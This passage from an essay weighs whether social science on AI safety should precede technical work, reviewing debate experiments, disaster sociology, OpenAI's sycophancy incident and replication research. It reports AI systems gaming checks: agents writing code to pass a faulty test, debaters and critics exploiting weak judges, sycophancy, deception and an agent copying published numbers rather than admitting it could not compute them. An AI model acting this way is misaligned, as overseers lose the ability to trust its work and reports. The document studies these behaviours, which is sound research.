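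Some opportunities disappear early. Governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules could affect how many drones they build later. Early rules can last for decades; the most recent major treaty on outer space has hardly changed in almost 60 years. Deals to share power are also easiest before anyone is clearly ahead. The United States and China, for example, might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything.

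Some work takes years however clever the advisers are. Governments need time to negotiate treaties, and politicians and company heads often stay in their jobs for years. Even if an AI could write an excellent treaty in an afternoon, legislators would still need time to read it, argue about it and vote. These delays are the strongest reason to start institutional work early, but they mostly support building institutions and only partly support studying them.

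People can also prepare institutions to use future AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention purchasing rules and privacy worries, which might keep advanced AI out of a government office when officials most need it. Officials may also distrust its advice, or follow only the parts they like. If AI progress becomes very fast, getting useful advice a few months sooner could be extremely valuable. Researchers who study organisations already examine why people ignore good advice, and could work on this problem without waiting for better AI.

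By the same reasoning, some technical work should come before the rest. Later AI could probably improve a training method, look for bugs in monitoring software or make a known precaution less burdensome. But people can't rely on an AI to establish its own trustworthiness, so they have to develop ways of checking AI systems that do research before they rely heavily on those systems. Karnofsky's 2013 suggestion that researchers leave many hard problems to later tools looks better now than it did then, but it doesn't apply to this problem.

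Social research also divides into work that can wait for better AI and work that can't. In three years, an AI could probably review everything published on arms control, or draft a detailed rule for a machine that doesn't exist yet, better than a professor could today, so neither deserves much funding now. But researchers need to interview the people who decide whether to release a model while those people still remember their reasons, and to run a trial inspection of a data centre to find out what goes wrong. An AI could analyse the interviews quickly in 2029, but only if researchers record them in 2026.

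## What has social research found out about AI safety so far?

If social science deserves to come first, it should have found things that engineers would have missed, and the people who build AI should have acted on them. By late 2026 there were enough results to check both, covering the people who supervise AI systems, the organisations that build them, and groups of AI agents that work together.

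### Can people supervise an AI that knows more than they do?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, proposed a research programme for social scientists. Developers train AI systems partly on people's judgements of their answers, and people judge badly when they are biased, hurried or ignorant of the subject. A system might therefore learn to give answers that merely sound right.

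Irving and Askell focused on a remedy called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and developers train the systems to win. Suppose one AI recommends a holiday in Bali. The other points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of this but can easily follow it. Irving and Askell hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win, because an opponent could expose a lie. But a judge who liked hearing his own prejudices would reward debaters for repeating them, so debate might improve the decisions of good judges but worsen those of bad ones.

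The AI systems of 2019 couldn't debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the debaters. In an early trial, two people looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge couldn't see the photograph, but each debater could reveal one pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won. In a trial about computer science, the judge sided with the liar because the judge had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed. After that, judges could ask questions during the debate.

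A team at OpenAI took up this work later in 2019, and *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, traces it partly to the call for research on the human side of safety. The team found ways to stop several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as giving evasive answers. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, then described one they couldn't stop, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false conclusion with only a few wrong steps. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Honest arguments can be just as long, so the judge can't tell them from dishonest ones.

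Irving and others had already seen that this could happen in theory. The experiments showed that it was easy to do. Barnes and Christiano could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

### Does debate help people find the truth?

Later researchers measured how often judges got the right answer, and at first they found that debate didn't help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer to a question about a story. They added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, which didn't help either.

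Three later groups got better results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used stories, but with experienced debaters recruited from New York University. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), AI systems debated claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), AI systems debated claims about little-known scientific and technical subjects. Every question in the table had two possible answers, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

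| Experiment | Human judges | Correct after debate | Correct in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 | 72% | 75%, with no arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, who took turns judging and debating | 84% | 74%, with one adviser |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | 70% | 60%, with one adviser |
| Carro and colleagues | 507, across five experiments | 58% | 49%, with one adviser |

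The judges in the 2022 experiment could read the story for up to five minutes, so they had some evidence of their own. Michael's judges never saw the story and relied on the quotations debaters chose to show them. Debate probably helps most when the debaters know something the judge can't look up, which is also the situation people worry about with advanced AI.

The comparison with one adviser makes debate look somewhat better than it should, because the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and an ordinary AI system would usually do better than that. But the comparison is useful for estimating how much harm a dishonest system could do. In about half of the cases where a human adviser misled a judge, the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence, and a more skilled adviser would presumably hide it better. When a debate misled the judge, the most common reason was that the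 honest side had missed a good point, which a more skilled debater should do less often. If this pattern holds for AI, debate will become more useful as AI systems improve, and relying on a single adviser will become more dangerous.

Rahman's results are encouraging because half of the judges were sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19. Debate raised the sceptics' accuracy from 62% to 69%, about as much as it helped the others. Carro and colleagues also chose people so that about half began with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, but some of that gain may have come from people who dropped a wrong answer and then guessed.

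Irving and Askell had asked whether teams would judge better than individuals. Carro and colleagues found that they did if the members voted. When confident votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% afterwards. Few engineers would have guessed this result, which is useful for designing review panels.

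Irving and Askell thought that training an advanced system might require thousands or tens of thousands of people to make millions of short judgements. Nobody has tried anything close to that scale. Companies would prefer AI judges, which are faster and cheaper, but the evidence on how well they judge is mixed. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges given human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, more often than people were. In Carro's experiments, debate helped one AI judge, GPT-5.2, but did not reliably help most of the others and made one small model much worse.

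Google DeepMind has since used debate to train a model, though only for research. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and the judge was a weaker AI model rather than a person. Without a critic, the first copy learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, this happened much less, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing at such length that it won almost every time, so the researchers had to limit its word count.

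The human experiments have influenced research more than products. Theorists have designed new forms of debate to deal with the long, flawed arguments that Barnes and Christiano found. Watching people argue in 2019 and 2020 revealed this problem years before AI systems could debate well enough to show it. Engineers needed the methods of social science for this work, but mostly not social scientists, because computer scientists ran many of the experiments themselves.

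### Is this sociology?

Most of this research is psychology. Irving and Askell listed the fields they wanted, including experimental psychology, economics, political science and law, but left out sociology and anthropology. They also wrote mainly about aligning AI with one person's values, because that was already hard enough. Their programme can show a company how to get better answers from its judges, but not who should choose the judges or what happens when a manager dislikes the verdict.

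The same year, Mona Sloane and Emanuel Moss made a broader request in *AI's social science deficit*, a short article in Nature Machine Intelligence, asking AI engineers to draw on many social sciences, including those that use qualitative methods such as interviews and long-term observation. For example, a researcher who spent six months with the people who rate AI answers might find that they rush because the company pays them by the task, which an experiment that pays everyone properly would miss.

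The debate experiments are good evidence that engineers should work with people who study human judgement, but they give little support to the claim that social science should come before technical work, because that claim is mainly about institutions.

### Why did NASA launch Challenger?

Sociologists have learned most about dangerous technology by studying disasters. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the flow of cooling water. Each fault was fairly small, and nobody could see how they had combined.

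Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in some systems because their parts interact in ways that nobody expects, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they give the system more parts that can interact. He concluded that people should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, however well their operators behave.

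Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. It broke apart because rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. The physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated this weakness at a televised hearing by putting a piece of the rubber in iced water, but people at NASA and its contractor had known for years that the seals were a problem.

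In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan explained why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger despite engineers' warnings. Hot gas had damaged the seals on several earlier flights. Each time, engineers studied the damage, noted that the shuttle had come back safely, and decided that this much damage was acceptable, and later they accepted a little more. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the evening before the launch, the contractor's engineers advised against flying because of the cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and the contractor's managers overruled the engineers. Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules, so stricter punishment for breaking rules would not have saved the crew.

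Engineers could find Challenger's faulty seal without help from social scientists, and some of them had tried to stop the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan needed years of reading documents and interviewing those involved to explain how careful people had come to accept the danger. But NASA made little use of her explanation. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven astronauts after a piece of foam damaged a wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The investigators drew heavily on Vaughan's work and recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme.

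Vaughan's book on the Challenger disaster had been in print for seven years when the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. NASA used the existing research only after this second disaster, which is a problem for the argument that more social research should come first.

### Do the lessons of old disasters apply to AI?

*Unsafe at any AUC* lists six organisational habits that recur in disasters and looks for the same habits in AI development. The organisations involved underestimate risks, reward the wrong things, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and blame the people at the controls.

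The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank shows how an organisation can find a danger and still ignore it. The bank's risk staff ran a test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt it badly, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss, its customers panicked, and it failed. An AI company could similarly dismiss a worrying test result by deciding that the test was unrealistic.

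Blaming the operator is already a problem with AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle, after the system failed to recognise her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to monitor a car that nearly always drove itself. People do this kind of work badly because their attention drifts. A company that promises to keep "a human in the loop" may therefore have someone to blame without making its system much safer.

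These cases were chosen because they ended badly. Many companies rush and hide bad news for years without a disaster, so the cases can't show how much such habits raise the risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* also excludes dangers from hypothetical future AI, so its lessons apply most directly to systems that people already use and help less with a model that hides its goals.

According to social research, companies can't adopt a safety culture ready-made. Appointing an official critic often achieves little, because colleagues treat the criticism as a formality. To be effective, the critic has to be independent and able to affect decisions. In one study of safety arguments for AI, a sociologist was especially valuable in this role.

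One of the best examples of good practice in this research came from software engineers. Many technology companies give each online service an "error budget", an amount of failure they will tolerate. A service with a target of working 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes a month. Once it has used those minutes, the team stops adding features and makes the service more reliable. Managers can overrule this, but they must explain why. The system works because managers agree to the limit before they have a product they badly want to release. Engineers can evidently solve some organisational problems without sociologists, at least when failures are frequent and easy to count, but nobody can set an error budget for a catastrophe that must never happen.

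### How did OpenAI miss GPT-4o's flattery?

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, far too flattering and agreeable. Its replies encouraged users' anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, began to correct it on Sunday and started withdrawing it on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how an update made its model sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer to be told that they are right. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. This fits Perrow's account of failures in which reasonable parts combine badly.

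Before the release, the standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Managers had to weigh that feeling against numbers that didn't support it. They released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

Challenger's engineers were in a similar position the night before the launch. They could see that something was wrong but couldn't quantify it, and their managers trusted measurable evidence. The comparison is limited because OpenAI, as far as its account shows, had not been accepting a little more flattery with each release, and because, unlike NASA, it could undo its mistake within days.

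OpenAI found the technical causes and the bad decision without a sociologist. Some of its staff were researching emotional reliance on AI, but its pre-release checks included neither their work nor a test for sycophancy. More research would not have helped unless somebody had used it in the release decision. OpenAI promised to do this by adding tests for sycophancy and by treating problems such as deception as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

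OpenAI may have kept that promise, since deception was one of its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. But it changed its process because it had embarrassed itself publicly, not because of Vaughan's work.

The account also leaves out details that outsiders could fill in, including how many testers were uneasy, how senior they were, and whether anyone was worried about a deadline. Vaughan could study Challenger so closely because a public investigation had collected an enormous number of documents and interviews, which nobody has done for an AI release.

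### Do AI companies keep their promises?

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as to test their models and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) each scored at least 60%, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

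A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. A company may have done the work without publishing anything, and Apple joined a year after the first signatories. Many of the commitments were also too vague to say what would count as keeping them. The White House had set up no way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done, so two years later outsiders still couldn't be sure which commitments had been kept.

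This research took a clear list of criteria and a lot of patient reading, but no advanced theory or engineering. Even so, AI engineers had no particular reason to do it, and companies that had done badly had a reason to avoid it. The results suggest that governments should write commitments that outsiders can check and decide in advance who will check them. A 2024 set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse already followed some of the study's recommendations, but it came before the study, so the study can't have caused the improvement.

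### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Companies increasingly have AI agents work in teams, where they can read and build on one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used methods from social psychology to study what happens when one member of such a team cheats. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and wrote down the design and predictions of each before running it.

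Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests used to check the programs was faulty, so every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed. A dishonest one could write a program that recognised the faulty test and gave the wrong answer needed to pass it. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' work, which labelled each program as accepted or rejected.

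The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

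Vaid started from research on how people respond to social norms. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, volunteers compared the lengths of lines after a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer. The volunteers went along with the group about a third of the time. Later research found that people are more likely to break a rule when they see that others have broken it. Vaid therefore expected agents to treat an accepted cheat as a sign that the group allowed cheating.

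The results support this in part. Agents were far more likely to copy a cheat labelled as accepted than the identical cheat with another label. Even when agents had no teammate's cheat to copy, one sentence explaining that the system accepted any program that passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. But a simpler explanation for some of the copying is that the record showed agents how to cheat. In one experiment, an anonymous piece of cheating code raised the number of cheats from 4 to 12 out of 60, and adding that it came from an accepted teammate made no difference. So an AI agent may copy its teammates without anything like a person's wish to fit in.

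Warnings worked well if they came early. When one teammate cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Similarly, Asch found that volunteers were much less likely to follow the group when a single ally gave the right answer. But once the system had labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

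Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents that had seen cheating accepted earlier in the same conversation were more likely to cheat on a new problem, but the effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. Cheating seems to depend on what an agent can currently see, which makes it easier to stop.

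These experiments are limited because about 80% of the agents were copies of one model and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. But something similar happened outside the laboratory when one of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

Carro and colleagues found that AI judges also follow the majority. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. When the panels mixed different models, the figures were 11% and 28%, so discussion moved the judges towards the truth. Research on human groups had already suggested that a crowd needs varied members to judge well. A company that uses AI to check AI could apply this now by using models from several developers.

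Engineers would probably have discovered on their own that agents copy cheats, and other researchers had reported it earlier in 2026. But engineers would have been less likely to compare an early warning with a late one, or to change only the label on a cheat, and those comparisons led to most of Vaid's practical advice. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, that honest agents be able to warn others before work is accepted, and that developers test models in teams as well as alone. A company that tested GPT-5.6 Luna only by itself would have seen it cheat 7% of the time and missed the 94% rate in teams.

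Vaid published the results in late November 2026, so it is too early to know whether developers will follow the advice. Better training might also make some of it unnecessary. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and, when it could see an accepted cheat, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so good results in one kind of team may not hold in another.

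## Is social science reliable enough to lead?

Vaid's results on cheating may not hold for every kind of AI model, and social scientists who study people have a similar problem. Critics of the precedence claim can use this to argue that even if social research is useful, a field that is often wrong shouldn't decide what everyone else works on. The strength of this objection depends on whether social scientists can predict what societies will do, whether their findings hold up when others repeat the work, and whether the institutions they design succeed.

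### Can social scientists predict social change?

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments. In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists received 39 months of American data and predicted the next 12 months. They could choose from 12 subjects, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarisation, and bias about race or women's careers. Six months later, 120 teams used newer data to forecast the remaining six months.

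The organisers divided each team's average error by the past error of a simple rule, which assumes that next month will be like this month. A score above 1 means the team did worse than the rule had done. In the first tournament, the teams' average score was above 1 on nine of the 12 subjects.

The organisers also compared the teams with 802 members of the public and with three simple statistical methods (the historical average, random month-to-month changes, and a straight-line trend). The teams clearly beat all three methods on only one subject in the first tournament and five in the second. They did no better than the public on eight subjects. The straight-line trend had about half the teams' error on polarisation in the second tournament.

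The first year of a pandemic was an unusually hard test, since several trends jumped and then partly returned to normal. But governments may need forecasts about AI in similarly unsettled times. About half of the teams used only theory or intuition, and they did worse than teams that also modelled past data. Simple models did better than complicated ones, and confident teams were no more accurate than others.

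A regulator more often needs to know what a particular rule would do, and here the evidence is better. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of research results. The average forecast predicted well which treatments would have larger effects, but overestimated those effects. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, so a government might learn as much by averaging many people's guesses as by asking one specialist.

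Forecasts about technology have not been much better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, about AI, climate, weapons and other dangers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a program that extended current trends. Anyone who distrusts sociologists for their poor forecasts should be just as wary of confident dates for superintelligence.

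### How many findings hold up?

In the early 2010s, the psychologist Brian Nosek and his colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original result only 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). SCORE, a much larger American project involving 865 researchers, published its main results in April 2026. One of its papers, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo et al., 2026), tested findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Findings from 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that new data showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

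The table also gives the typical strength of the effects as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Discipline | Papers tested | Share replicated | Original effect | Effect in new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 43% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
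| Psychology | 58 | 49% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The samples are too small to rank the disciplines. But in political science and sociology, which matter most to the claim that social science should come first, the typical effect shrank to about a third of its original size. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation in an outcome, and one of 0.03 for about a tenth of 1%. An AI law based on an effect that small would probably make no noticeable difference.

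A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because people and circumstances change. The project also tested only positive findings, some of which probably showed large effects by chance. It left out qualitative research, so its results don't show whether Vaughan was right about Challenger. Such case studies may be more reliable than experiments or less reliable, but researchers can't check them by repeating the events.

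The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a different SCORE test, in which at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers. About 74% of the analyses supported the original conclusion, 24% were inconclusive and 2% supported the opposite conclusion. Natural scientists have similar trouble. When Nosek worked with cancer biologists to repeat 50 experiments on animals and human cells, fewer than half of the results held up.

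Tyner and colleagues think the real problem is overconfidence. Officials can guard against it by not relying on a single study and by asking a panel which findings it trusts. In SCORE, the two groups who tried to predict which findings would replicate were right 76% and 78% of the time.

### Kidneys, radio licences and fishing grounds

Social scientists have also designed institutions that work. Many patients who need a kidney have a relative who would give one but is a poor biological match. Suppose Anna can't give a kidney to her husband Ben, and Carl can't give one to his wife Dina, but Anna's kidney suits Dina and Carl's suits Ben. If the couples swap, both patients get a transplant. American surgeons had arranged only a few swaps by 2004, when the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published a method for finding swaps among large numbers of patient-donor pairs. They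 then helped surgeons in New England set up an exchange. About a thousand Americans a year now receive a kidney through such programmes.

AI governance is harder than organizing transplant swaps because safety rules often leave the companies that follow them worse off, whereas every patient in a swap gains. Surgeons also find out quickly whether a transplant has worked. The closest parallel is a later problem with the exchanges, when some hospitals arranged the easy swaps themselves and sent only their hardest cases to the shared pool, which left fewer matches for everyone. AI companies might similarly share only the safety research they lose least by sharing.

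Auctions of radio licences are more like AI governance, because they involve a few rich companies that look for ways around the rules. The United States used to award licences through hearings, and later by lottery, which let speculators win and resell them. In 1994 it began using auctions designed by economists, including Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson. Companies bid for many licences at once over many rounds, so a company that wanted neighbouring areas could change its plans as prices rose. American auctions have since raised more than $200 billion.

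Small details could ruin an auction. In 1990, New Zealand held one in which the winner paid the second-highest bid. One company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6 because nobody else had made a serious offer. In some early American auctions, bidders used the last digits of their bids to tell rivals which licences to leave alone, until the regulator restricted the bids they could make. Economists got better at designing auctions because governments kept holding them and could measure the results. A government could improve a licensing system for AI in the same way, as long as no early mistake was catastrophic.

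The political scientist Elinor Ostrom mostly studied institutions that other people had designed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had shared fisheries, forests or irrigation systems for a long time without ruining them. In Alanya, in Turkey, fishers listed the good fishing spots, drew lots for them each September and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. Anyone who took somebody else's spot would meet its rightful user, so the fishers could mostly enforce the rule themselves. Ostrom found that successful communities tended to have clear membership, rules that the users could change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for these principles.

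Like fishers who share a fishery, leading AI developers are a small group who deal with one another repeatedly and share a danger. But AI developers do much of their work in secret, whereas fishers can see each other's boats, so Ostrom's principles would work better with reliable ways to monitor chips. Small penalties for a first offence also suit overfishing better than AI, because one cheating fisher takes only a few extra fish, while a single developer could cause the shared danger alone.

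These cases are famous because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often such designs fail. They do suggest that social scientists design institutions best when people agree on the goal, can soon measure whether they are reaching it, and can try again. Rules for reporting AI accidents come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a treaty against superintelligence doesn't.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

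Technical alignment should have to meet the same standard. Its researchers rely heavily on benchmarks, fixed sets of tests that score AI models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything apart from general capability. They combined each model's results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it. In the table, 100% would mean the more capable model always looked safer, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to look less safe.

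| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when a question lacks information | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving well in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

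A developer could raise its scores on the first three by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. People may still benefit if a model repeats fewer myths, but the improvement would probably have come without any safety research. The negative results are more useful to safety researchers because they show problems that greater capability alone won't fix.

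Those models are now old, but a newer study found similar problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) applied a method that social scientists have used to check their own tests since the 1950s. Two tests of the same trait should rank people similarly, and tests of different traits should agree less. Across 53 AI models and 56 benchmarks, safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. A benchmark's scoring method, such as multiple choice or an AI judge, predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than its subject did.

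One widely used bias test includes questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might say John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Scores on this test correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Commercial developers often report only this measure of bias.

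Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are bad, because safety may consist of several separate qualities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) supports this with an analysis of eight benchmarks and 134 models, which found three separate abilities. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a single safety score would hide this trade-off.

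Benchmarks for AI agents have similar weaknesses. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) compared 18 models on three of them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but last at recognising harmless behaviour. It may have done well on the first test partly because it was bad at completing tasks of any kind. On another measure, a program that labelled everything "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 models.

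Wang and colleagues also nearly made a mistake familiar to social scientists, which is to draw a conclusion from too small a sample. With seven models, they found a strong trade-off between two kinds of safety, a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. They could test 11 more models, but a political scientist who studies rivalry between superpowers has few cases and can't create more. Being able to collect more data is a real advantage for technical research, though it doesn't help much if the tests measure the wrong thing. Unreliability is therefore a poor reason to put technical alignment ahead of social science, and engineers have had to borrow social scientists' methods to find out how unreliable their own tests are.

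### Is weak knowledge a reason to spend more?

Supporters of the precedence claim can reply that poor knowledge of institutions is a reason to fund more research on them. Suppose a government must choose between two ways of inspecting AI companies. One would prevent $100 million more harm than the other, but nobody knows which, so a guess would be right half the time. A study that picks the better one 60% of the time is worth $10 million on average, and further research that raises this to 75% is worth another $15 million. Even quite unreliable research can therefore be worth funding. But the further research is worth nothing if it arrives after the government has made an irreversible choice, or if the government ignores it as NASA ignored Vaughan's book.

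The reply also assumes that money can fix the weakness, which is sometimes true. In SCORE, other researchers could at least roughly reproduce 91% of papers whose authors had shared both data and code, but only 38% when they had to rebuild the data from public sources. Paying researchers to share their work is cheap, and many journals have tightened their rules since 2018. Newer data also helped in the forecasting tournaments. Teams that entered both tournaments forecast the same six months twice, and their later forecasts had smaller errors. But the Collingridge dilemma limits what money can do, because some facts about AI's effects won't exist until people have used it widely.

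Alignment researchers can make the same argument, since their knowledge is weak too. It supports spending more on both fields but doesn't show which should come first. Funding more of a weak science is also less risky than letting it set the agenda. If a sociologist's study is wrong, a government may adopt one bad rule, but if sociologists choose the problems for everyone else, their mistakes will waste other researchers' time as well.

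### Is AI making social science better?

AI has begun to help check other researchers' calculations. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two AI agents the data and code from 54 papers, without the papers themselves. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93% of 221 tasks right and fully reproduced 78% of the papers. For OpenAI's Codex, the figures were 62% and 36%. Nearly all the tasks came from results that people had already reproduced, so these figures measure the agents' skill, not how much of social science can be reproduced. Developers have released stronger models since then.

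The agents were less trustworthy when they had the published results. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents correctly identified all ten. When Alizadeh and colleagues also supplied the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63%, because it tended to copy the printed number instead of reporting that it couldn't calculate one. The researchers could also nudge agents into searching for an analysis that confirmed the original result. Journals that use AI to check papers should therefore hide the published results from it.

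AI can also predict what a study will find. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before their studies, then compared the forecasts with results published after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, the typical error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 0.053 standard deviations, equivalent to about 0.8 points on an exam where marks have a standard deviation of 15 points. Guessing the average result of the other papers gave a typical error of about 1.2 points. The models also gave wider ranges for results that were harder to predict.

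This is much more encouraging than the social scientists' record on trends, although predicting the result of a planned experiment is easier than predicting a country's mood during a pandemic. A government could use such forecasts to discard weak policies before paying for a trial. Vivalt also concludes that if AI can already predict economists' results this well, many of their studies add little, and they should perhaps attempt more ambitious ones.

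Some researchers use AI to imitate study participants. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on responses from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, 2025). In studies it had not seen, its predictions were 26% closer to the real spread of answers than the original model's. But a model can produce believable answers and still be wrong about what a policy would change. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this objection in its title. A review, *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), reports that these models have blind spots on gender, ethnicity and social norms. SCORE also tested three automated systems for predicting which findings would replicate, and none was consistently good at it, though teams began that work in 2019, when AI was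 much weaker.

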